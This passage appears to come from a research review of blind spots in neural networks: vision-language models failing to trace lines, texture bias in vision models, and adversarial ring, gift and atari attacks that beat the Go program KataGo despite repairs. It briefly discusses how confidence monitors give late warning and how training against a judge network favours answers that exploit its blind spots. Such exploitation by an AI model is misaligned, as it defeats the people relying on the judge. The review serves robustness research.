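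The earlier failures were therefore not evidence that transformers cannot decide connectivity in pictures of this size. S4 had an advantage because its initial weights already favoured long memory, and pretraining gave transformers a comparable advantage. These results do not contradict the theorems about depth, because every Path-X picture is the same size. S4 also has a fixed number of layers that it computes in parallel, so it probably faces a similar limit on much larger problems, by Merrill and Sabharwal's argument about parallel designs.

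### Inside or outside a closed curve

A related task is to decide whether a point lies inside a closed curve. One method is to draw a straight line from the point to the edge of the picture and count how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means the point is inside. This reduces the problem to computing parity, so missing a single crossing gives the wrong answer. Another method is to spread a label inward from the edge of the picture and stop it at the curve. Points that the label never reaches are inside.

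*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2021) showed that quite small segmentation networks, which label every pixel, can in principle tell which pixels lie inside any closed curve. When trained, however, most of the networks learned rules that failed on unfamiliar curves. Only recurrent networks trained on small pictures learned a rule that worked for almost every curve. Recurrent networks are easier to train on small pictures because these need fewer steps.

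This is better evidence for recurrence than Pathfinder provides, because the test curves were of a different kind from the training curves. The networks without recurrence could also represent the right answer, so the advantage is still in what networks learn.

### Tracing wires and spirals

Current vision-language models use a vision encoder to turn patches of an image into vectors, which a language model processes along with the prompt. Both parts are usually transformers, so attention can link any two patches in one layer. If the main difficulty in following a line were the distance between its parts, these models should have little trouble doing it.

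In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025), Berman and Deng showed models a circuit board with wires leading from numbered ports to components, and asked where a particular wire ended. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 27% of the time. Almost every model did better when each wire had its own colour, because it could match the colour at the port to the colour at the component instead of following the wire. This is another shortcut, and a test that used only differently coloured wires would have hidden the weakness.

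The wires in that test could cross, which makes them harder to follow. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all crossings and overlaps and placed coloured dots along each wire. The models had to list the dots in order, and an answer counted only if the whole list was correct. Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly for 76.7% of the wires, GPT-5.4 for 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12.5%. Between 40% and 54% of the errors were jumps, in which a model started on the right wire but switched to following a neighbouring one.

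Hong and colleagues then drew a single spiral with eight dots and wound it more and more tightly. The line kept the same length and thickness, so only the distance between neighbouring turns changed.

| | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

A limit on the number of steps cannot explain this drop, because both spirals require the same number. Difficulty seeing fine detail is not the main cause either, since doubling the resolution of the images did not help substantially. As the turns got closer together, most models jumped outward to a dot on the next turn more often.

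To find out where information about the path is lost, the team trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At the patch containing a dot, one probe was trained to predict that dot's colour and another to predict the colour of the next dot along the path.

| Other paths nearby | Model traces the path correctly | Probe reads the current dot | Probe reads the next dot |
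|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

The figures for the next dot come from the best layer of the vision encoder. Hong and colleagues conclude that information about where the path continues already weakens in the encoder, before the language model processes it. If so, a better final readout would not be enough. But the probe was right only 57% of the time on pictures that the model traced perfectly, so the model must get much of this information in a way the probe misses. The probe results show that neighbouring paths disturb the encoder, but they don't establish that this disturbance causes the wrong answers.

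Larger encoders made little difference to the probe's results, although the comparison covered only a modest range of sizes, from 302 to 411 million parameters in one family of models and from 151 to 545 million in another. Instructions for tracing a line step by step did not help much either. The models could write sensible instructions themselves but did not benefit from being given those instructions.

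Written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 percentage points, while most of the other models gained little. GPT-5.4 used nearly seven times as many reasoning tokens on tight spirals as on loose ones. It listed the dots along the line on loose spirals, but on tight ones it tried to reconstruct the figure geometrically by dividing it into rings and working out how they joined. That method can produce the right answer for a spiral, but it would be of little use for an irregular tangle of wires.

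### Crossings

Each of the 6,192 pictures in *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) contains a single path of straight segments with a coloured marker at every corner. The models had to list all the markers in order.

| Model | Whole path correct | Individual markers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
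| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

Accuracy fell most sharply where the path crossed itself. Models were fairly reliable just before the first crossing and then often took the wrong branch. Extra lines near the path reduced accuracy less, though the effect accumulated as a model passed more of them. Accuracy also declined, more gradually, on paths that were winding or had more corners.

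Petrova and colleagues blame mainly crossings, while Hong and colleagues found serious failures without any. The two results are compatible because the difficulty in both tests is choosing the right continuation when a wrong one is close by. Petrova's program rejected drawings in which separate stretches of the path came too close together, so a model could confuse one stretch with another mainly at crossings. On a tight spiral, a model can make the same mistake almost anywhere.

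More reasoning did not reliably help here either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse when it set its own reasoning length, although it used more than twice as many tokens. On a selection of hard paths, GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons at length, got 57.5% right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro returned an answer for only 60.4% of those paths, but 95.2% of its answers were correct, so a larger budget might have raised its score considerably.

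As far as their makers have disclosed, these models all use transformers, yet their scores range from 8% to 82%. Differences in training, size and how they process images must account for much of that range. The two studies don't rule out a large benefit from recurrence, because neither included a recurrent model of comparable size. Both also predate the models that led Humanity's First Exam in November 2026, so the best current scores may be higher.

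### Silhouettes and global shape

In September 2026, a study in the journal *iScience* reported a weakness that looks similar. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 image-recognition networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures of objects from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its outline. The networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes, and no network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

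In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Voss (2026) describes the gap as structural and says that more data or larger models would not close it. A weakness shared by 200 designs does not show this, because the networks could also have been trained in similar ways. Voss also reports the study's leading hypothesis, which is about training: in large collections of photographs, texture predicts the label so well that training does little to make networks learn shape.

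Other experiments confirm that networks rely less on shape than people do. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks identified the outline in 35% of trials on average, compared with 87% for people. The tests differed, though. The researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture, but for the networks they measured the probability given to each.

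Kayyam (2026), in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that this reliance on texture is built into convolutional networks and will persist without new architectures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides some support for this. It tested 86 networks on pairs of pictures made from the same patches in different arrangements. Each arrangement depicts a different object, so a network has to use the layout of the whole picture to recognise both. The best networks were transformers such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and they lost this ability when the researchers restricted which distances attention could cover. But these transformers were also trained without category labels or on pictures paired with text, so their architecture may not fully explain their performance.

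Global shape and connectivity both depend on how distant parts of a picture relate to each other, but a small change can matter more for connectivity. A gap of a few pixels in a curve can disconnect two dots, while the same gap in the outline of a cat leaves the cat recognisable. A network can also recognise the silhouette from a few distinctive parts, such as the ears and tail, without tracing the outline between them. In the terms Hahn and Rofin used for strings of digits, recognising a shape is closer to majority, where one digit seldom matters, and connectivity can be as sensitive to small changes as parity. DINOv2's success with rearranged patches therefore gives little reason to expect that it could tell which of two tangled curves passes through a dot.

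## Can the Go failure be trained away or designed out?

Go researchers can change how a program trains or how its network is built, then train a new adversary against the result. If the adversary still wins, its games show whether the blind spot survived or moved to positions the repair did not cover. None of the vision studies tried to repair a network and then search for new pictures that would defeat the repair.

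In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original ring attack, tested three repairs this way. They chose Go because it looked like an easy case. The programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can choose only among legal moves, and defending a ring correctly is good play, so a defence need not weaken the programs overall. The target was also clear, since a person can explain the defence to a novice in a few words.

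The researchers' attackers had the same access to the program as the original attacker and also used 600 visits a move. When the researchers trained a new attacker starting from an old one, they counted the computation spent on both.

### Hand-made ring positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions based on the original attack. At first these games made up 0.08% of the total. Go players online then found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as David Wu added them.

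KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, the adversary won nearly half of its games. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions, which had trained on rings for more than twice as long.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | New ring attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of KataGo's |
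|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wu added positions from the attacks on the December version to the training data for the May 2024 version. The next attacker got KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring instead.

The rising win rates don't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because each attacker followed a different training schedule. At 4,096 visits, every new attacker won less often than the original attacker, which won 97% of its games against the unrepaired program. Training on ring positions therefore gave KataGo some protection, but an expert could still reproduce the new attacks by hand.

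### The gift attack

Another attacker beat the December 2023 version without using rings. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early snapshot of the original adversary, from before it relied on rings, so that it would explore other strategies. It won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 that are enough for superhuman play. Its training took 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

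This attack exploits superko, a rule in most Go rule sets that forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

In a simplified example, three points lie in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle one and the other two empty. KataGo adds a stone on the left. The adversary plays on the right and captures both stones. KataGo could capture the adversary's stone by playing in the middle again, but this would leave a single KataGo stone in the middle, as before the exchange. Superko forbids this repetition, so KataGo has lost two stones and cannot capture one in return.

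In real games, the adversary sets up the exchange so that the blocked recapture brings one of its dead groups back to life, and KataGo loses far more than two stones. Giving up the two stones is a strange mistake, because KataGo trained with superko, its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the exchange would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal. The explanation may be that the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the stones away, so the input cannot mark it in time unless the search looks ahead. The attack does work less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searches deeply.

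The gift attack exploits a separate blind spot, which concerns repeated positions rather than connections across the board, so ring training was very unlikely to fix it. The experiment also doesn't show that ring training caused this weakness, which may have existed before the training.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process by training KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. They started from the unrepaired KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When KataGo's win rate stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most of its games or reached a compute limit.

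The share of games devoted to attacks was more than 200 times as high as in KataGo's first ring training. Nobody had to write positions by hand, and the program played whole games against the attacker instead of starting mid-fight.

The method worked well against familiar attackers. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it could also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the defenders rarely reached 100%, even though their opponents played very badly apart from the attack. The defenders also remained vulnerable when they used only a few visits.

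The researchers then trained a ninth attacker against the final defender. It won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, and its training used 26% as much computation as the defender's. The defender's total includes the computation used to train the eight earlier attackers, since it could not have trained without them.

All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, location and especially the shape of the attacker's group inside them. The ninth attacker tends to use a very small group. People barely notice these differences and find each version about equally easy to stop, but the defenders had to learn the versions more or less separately and did not learn the rule that covers all of them.

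The fifth, sixth and eighth defenders held up well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the ninth attacker later beat every defender in the series, even at high visit counts. So the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training.

Nine rounds of training also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. The unrepaired network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. In principle, a network could learn to resist attacks without becoming weaker.

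### The atari attack

The ninth attacker had developed alongside the defenders. To see what an attacker without that history could do, Tseng and colleagues trained another one from the snapshot they had used for the gift attack and gave it no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. It again found a ring attack.

This attacker leaves many stones in atari, meaning the opponent can capture them on the next move, while KataGo forms a long, narrow ring. It won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training computation as the defender. Against the defender at 256 visits, it won over 60% after 500 days of training on a single graphics processor. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the unrepaired KataGo.

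Deeper search largely stopped the atari attack, which won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving by then. Another attacker, which used a different type of ring, won 91% of its games at 512 visits but also failed when the defender searched more. By contrast, the original adversary had progressed quickly from low visits to high ones against the unrepaired program.

The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo at higher visits. But if the researchers had tested only these two outside attackers, they would have concluded that the final defender was nearly safe at 4,096 visits, even though the ninth attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

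### Too many kinds of ring fight

In the Go Magic interview, David Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the hand-made positions it used to get wrong. This is consistent with the attackers' win rates, because an attacker needs only a few kinds of ring that KataGo still misjudges and can steer every game towards them.

Wu doubts that more examples alone will completely fix the failure. When two groups race to capture each other, the outcome depends on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, and how many extra moves the attacker needs before it can fill them. It also depends on the size of each group's eyes and on any fights in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. Three or four groups may be involved at once. If one group forms a ring, the ring's size and shape matter too. Wu calls the resulting range of possibilities a "combinatorial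 explosion".

For example, six such factors with ten possible values each would give a million combinations. KataGo's training site recorded about 133,000 new games in one week in mid-2026. If a few tenths of a percent of them started from hand-made positions, that would be only a few hundred games, many of them probably similar.

The variety can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary capturing races vary just as much and KataGo plays most of them well. But self-play supplies ordinary races in enormous numbers. To handle rings, the network needs either a large supply of ring examples or a better rule, which no training so far has produced. Wu notes that people, by contrast, often understand the idea after a few examples.

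The repair also has to continue as KataGo changes. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists a network that outside users fine-tuned in late 2024. In April 2025, this network was about as strong as the official ones or slightly stronger. According to the page, it might fall behind on fixes for particular blind spots, because the official networks were still being trained on those blind spots.

### Replacing convolutions with a transformer

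The other repair was to change the network's design. Convolutions might encourage a network to judge a large group by a local rule that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which relies on attention. They trained the new network from scratch, only on games it played against itself, so it could not copy mistakes from a convolutional program.

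The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 days on a single graphics processor. The team estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of its three games against professionals.

Without further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its win rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its new strategy tends towards crowded boards with small groups inside the ring. A human expert could also carry out this attack. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards.

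Training the attacker took 467% as much computation as training the transformer, the only case in which an attacker used more than the program it beat. However, most of the attacker's computation went into the original attack on KataGo. The further training took about 409 days, compared with 563 days for the transformer.

Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the blind spot. Too few layers is also an unlikely cause, because 16 layers that each double a point's reach are far more than a Go board requires. Very shallow networks may have an additional problem. The KataGo project warns that one strong six-block network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak in fights over very large groups. But all of Tseng and colleagues' attackers also have six blocks, and after enough training they judge rings well enough to capture them.

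The researchers think self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays an opponent with its own habits is unlikely to explore unusual positions. The transformer's game against the professional Ryan Li supports this indirectly. Li opened with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence that earlier Go programs were known to misplay. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to correct this weakness, but the transformer had not. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the transformer seems to have had the same weakness.

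The test is limited because the transformer was trained with only about a fortieth of the computation used to train the unrepaired KataGo. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better.

### Mixing convolution and attention

Combining convolutional and transformer blocks has given the most encouraging result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues describe ResTNet, a network that alternates the two. They first tested several six-block arrangements on small 9-by-9 boards against four KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, repeated once, won 60.8%.

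For the full-size board, they trained two networks of ten blocks on the same million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its ten. Both then played the original ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings in which a ring had already formed, 720 games in total.

| Test | Convolution only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the adversary's attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
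| Average squared error in judging who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The two networks learned from the same games, so the difference in design probably accounts for the improvement. This comparison is therefore the best evidence that architecture matters for rings. The improvement on ladders, which also depend on distant stones, supports the same conclusion.

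ResTNet is still often wrong. In the ownership test, it gives each point a value between −1 (White will own it) and 1 (Black will own it). A fully confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4, and always answering 0 would give an error of 1. ResTNet's average squared error of 1.07 could therefore mean that it is confidently wrong about roughly a quarter of the points and right about the rest, which would fit its losses to the attack.

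Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against ResTNet. The original adversary had learned to beat KataGo, and its win rate against a different program is weak evidence of what a retrained attacker could do. Tseng and colleagues' transformer looked almost safe against the same adversary until they trained the adversary further. Ju and colleagues' test starts with a ring on the board, which makes it harder for the defender, but it covers only 24 openings from one style of attack. Their networks also learned from human games, so the result may not carry over to networks trained by self-play.

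### KataGo's transformer networks

The KataGo project released transformer-based networks in mid-2026. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses players' games, switched to the strongest of them about a week later and reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Rings often arise in such fights, but this is a company's general claim about its own service, not a test of the ring attack.

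Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on rings as of early December 2026. To separate the effect of the design from that of the data, such a test would have to compare a transformer and a convolutional network trained on the same ring positions, with an attacker retrained against each.

A loss by KataGo doesn't always point to a blind spot. Shin Jin-seo won the final game of his two-stone handicap match against it in July 2026 by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). News reports of the match don't mention ring attacks, and *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (이데일리, 2026) attributes his comeback to playing his own style instead of imitating AI.

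### Does a costlier attack count as progress?

None of the repairs made ring attacks impossible, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that all three increased the computation needed to win. Whether that is progress depends partly on how one counts the earlier training that an attacker builds on. Their totals include it, although the next attacker doesn't have to repeat it. Subtracting it gives the computation needed for each new step.

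| Program attacked | New training for the attack, in days on one graphics processor | Win rate | Program's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired KataGo | 2,223 | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 409 | 78% | 65,536 |

Between the December 2023 and May 2024 versions, KataGo's own training used about 8,000 days of computation. An existing attacker needed 293 days of computation to adapt to the May version. This comparison overstates how much computation the defence required, because most of KataGo's training was meant to make it stronger in general, not to fix how it handled rings. It does show that the computation needed to attack a repaired KataGo was not steadily increasing.

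The nine rounds of training did more to increase the computation needed for an attack. The atari attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computation to reach the same level of success against a defender using 1,024 visits instead of 256, largely because the defender's search added computation to every training game. At 4,096 visits, the attacker made almost no progress.

Once an attack is known, defending against it also seems to take less computation than producing it. In the nine rounds, producing the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders against them. If the program could keep learning while an attacker practised on it, the attacker would lose the fixed target that all these attacks relied on. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence, along with faster ways to generate varied attacks and training against a population of different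 opponents, but they did not test any of the three.

Computation is the wrong measure for an attack that people can learn, however. Finding a new kind of ring may take hundreds of days on a graphics processor, but an expert who has seen the games can repeat it by hand. The paper therefore also proposes a standard based on human skill. A program fails it if, at any point in a game, a person of ordinary skill who took over for a few moves would consistently and deliberately get a much better result.

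Every defence in the study fails this standard, because a person could save the rings that the program loses. Fewer misjudged rings are still a clear improvement for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But against an opponent who is trying to win, making attacks harder to develop protects the program only until somebody develops one and publishes the games.

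## Can a superhuman system be trusted in rare situations?

Most people who rely on a strong system never face an opponent who has studied its weaknesses. They mainly want to know how often it will fail in ordinary use. They usually estimate this by running the system many times and counting the failures, which works well for common failures but gives little information about rare ones.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

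Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, and the standard formula for the margin of error also gives zero, as if the system could never fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2022) describes a common approximation for this case, the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

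Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives a short derivation. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean run still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A test of 3,000 trials usually misses rarer failures. One that occurs once in 10,000 trials has a 74% chance of not appearing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Even a 0.1% failure rate can mean many failures. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so a fault that affected 0.1% of rides would occur about 500 times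 a week.

The rule also assumes that later use will contain the same mix of situations as the test. The overall failure rate is

Σ (share of situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

and a test measures this sum only for its own mix. A situation can be rare in testing for reasons that have very different consequences later.

Some situations are rare by chance and stay rare. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of Go games. The mix of positions hardly changes for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, so KataGo's past record is a good guide to how well it will do.

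Other situations are rare at first but can become common when circumstances change. Bhatia's puzzle-solving model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards but failed on nearly solved ones, which random scrambling almost never produces. If people started using the model to finish puzzles they had almost completed, it would mostly receive nearly solved boards, and its 99.9% record would no longer predict its results.

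An adversary looks for situations in which a system fails. When KataGo faces the ring attack, rings appear in nearly every game, and KataGo loses more than 97% of the games at a superhuman setting. More random testing would do little to prevent this, because an adversary needs only one type of failure that it can reliably cause, however rare that type is in ordinary play.

### The case against relying on average strength

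Gleave and colleagues, who did much of their work at the research organisation FAR AI, concluded from the ring attack that a capable system is not necessarily robust. In 2023 they advised against using AI in any security-critical setting and urged serious caution wherever a failure could endanger people.

Their case is persuasive partly because KataGo should have been a difficult target, which is why Wang and colleagues chose it. It was far stronger than any person and had trained entirely on games against an opponent that was trying to win. This self-play still left an exploit that an amateur can use. That is surprising because an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so one might expect real self-play to remove at least the exploits that are easy to find. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* argues that robustness will probably be even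 harder to achieve in open-ended tasks outside games.

KataGo's confidence gave no useful warning either. A common safeguard is to pass a decision to a person when a system is unsure, but KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost the ring. In some games the estimate then swung wildly before settling on a loss. A monitor for such swings would usually have raised the alarm too late.

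Another safeguard is to let several systems vote. Suppose three programs each misjudge one position in 1,000. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in only about three positions in a million. If they all misjudge the same positions, the majority is still wrong once in 1,000. The independently built Go engines come close to the second case when they judge rings, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the shared flaw.

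A mixed team of engines might still stop an attack that, like the original adversary's, depends on how one engine plays. But a person can adapt to different moves, and all the engines would still rate the ring as safe.

Gleave and colleagues also worry about using one network to supervise another. Developers often train a system to earn high scores from a second network that judges its answers. If the judge has a blind spot, training will favour answers that exploit it, even if nobody intends an attack. People can correct each exploit with new ratings, so blind spots make training more expensive but may not make it unsafe. This works only if people can tell when the judge is wrong, which is hardest where the system is better than they are.

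The argument is weakest where it generalizes from Go to other fields. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They mention automated trading and self-driving cars as areas where a similar failure could be disastrous, but they tested neither. Strong language and vision networks also have systematic weaknesses, though few of the studies that found them involved an adversary.

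### People have blind spots too

One reply is that an occasional absurd mistake is a poor reason to prefer a person, because people also fail in unusual situations and society relies on them anyway. People even get easy questions wrong. According to Faisal, the human raters in Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' tests scored at least 96%.

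A Go player with a few months' experience might save many of the rings that KataGo loses to the ring attack. The criticism is that KataGo plays these positions worse than people do, so pointing out that people also make mistakes does not answer it.

Nobody has searched for human blind spots with comparable effort, for example by playing a million games against a top professional who could not learn from them. Such a search might well find some. But a professional who kept losing in the same way would change how they played, while a program with fixed weights would not. Every copy of the program also has the same weakness, so an attack that works on one works on all of them. Human mistakes vary more from person to person, so consulting a second person is more useful than consulting a second copy of the program.

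### What the attacker needed

A second reply is that the contest was unfair. The adversary could look up KataGo's likely move in any position, and training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. In the online discussion that Wu joined, one reader compared this to querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, and doubted that someone who won that way could claim to have beaten him. Another reader answered that anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found.

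The objection applies to finding the attack, not to repeating it. Kellin Pelrine learned the method from published games and beat a KataGo program on a public server without needing the simulation or the computation. Other people used it against FineArt, whose code is not public. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and then use it against a closed one.

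People can sometimes find a failure without such preparation. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recall the fourth game of Lee Sedol's 2016 match against the Go program AlphaGo. Lee had no copy of the program to practise against. AlphaGo had not anticipated his move 78, and it then made an error and lost its only game of the match. A single error doesn't establish a blind spot, however.

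The reply is right about ordinary use. As far as Wang and colleagues know, KataGo was publicly available for years before anyone exploited the ring weakness, so someone who reviewed games with it in 2021 ran very little risk. A company can also make attacks harder to develop by limiting access to its system or changing the weights often. Neither measure protects it from a known attack that still works on the new weights.

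### What "superhuman" measures

In early 2023, an online post argued that probably no Go program was superhuman, because strong human players could beat the best ones. An earlier version implied that Go had become "unsolved". Several readers objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody had done for full-size Go.

The dispute over "superhuman" is harder to settle, since the word usually refers to a rating. In the Elo system, which many games use, a player with a lead of D rating points should score, on average,

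1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1. A lead of 500 points corresponds to about 95%. One reader in the discussion cited Wang and colleagues' estimate that their version of KataGo overtook the highest-rated human at about 128 playouts, a measure of search similar to visits, and led by more than 500 points at 512.

A single rating can predict results only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. The ring adversary is an exception. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of four ratings can predict all those results.

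FAR AI's summary of its later work, *Beyond the Board*, describes Go programs as "supposedly superhuman" in one sentence and as far superhuman in the next.

The critics are therefore right that KataGo is still superhuman by the usual definition, which is based on average results against a population of players. That definition doesn't cover the worst result a particular opponent could force. A buyer who takes "superhuman" to mean "safe against any person" has misunderstood the rating, but developers make this mistake more likely when they don't say which opponents and situations the rating covers.

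### Exact algorithms beside the network

A short program can count items, find cycles and decide connectivity without error when it has an exact list of the input, so some of these tasks do not require a network's judgement. Whether the larger system can be trusted then depends on how it uses the program's answer.

Conventional code gives KataGo's network liberty counts, but the network still misevaluates rings because the counts are only an input and can't override its evaluation. The patch against the pass attack does override the network, and it stopped that attack completely.

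No comparable rule exists for rings. A program can detect a ring and count its liberties exactly, but the ring's survival depends on how both sides play. Go programmers have an exact test for groups that cannot be captured even if their owner never defends them. KataGo could use it to flag rings that lack this guarantee, but in the middle of a game the test would also flag many groups that are safe in practice. KataGo would still need its network and search to judge the flagged groups.

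### Checking answers against each other

If nobody can tell whether a superhuman system's answer is right, it may still be possible to show that two of its answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general test. A rule has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where f is the system, P is a relation between inputs, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. For example, if a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

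They applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, which searched 400 positions per evaluation. The program rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.25 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
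| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

These failures are rare but can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela Chess Zero recommended a move that reduced its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

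Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found that plotting failures against search on logarithmic scales gave a nearly straight line. If this trend continued, making failures 1,000 times rarer would take at least 2,000 times as much search.

They also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produced the largest contradictions. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, the share of rotated boards whose rating changed by more than 0.75 rose from 0.01% to 0.09%, while the share with changes above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%. Random tests alone can be reassuring because they find fewer severe failures than a targeted search.

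Later work on another chess engine, Stockfish, is more encouraging. Hu and colleagues report that one team found frequent inconsistencies when Stockfish searched ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves. A second team reproduced the inconsistencies but found that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper and was tested on positions from real games. Conventional search may remove many inconsistencies in chess, but in Go the ring attack still won most of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched with ten million visits.

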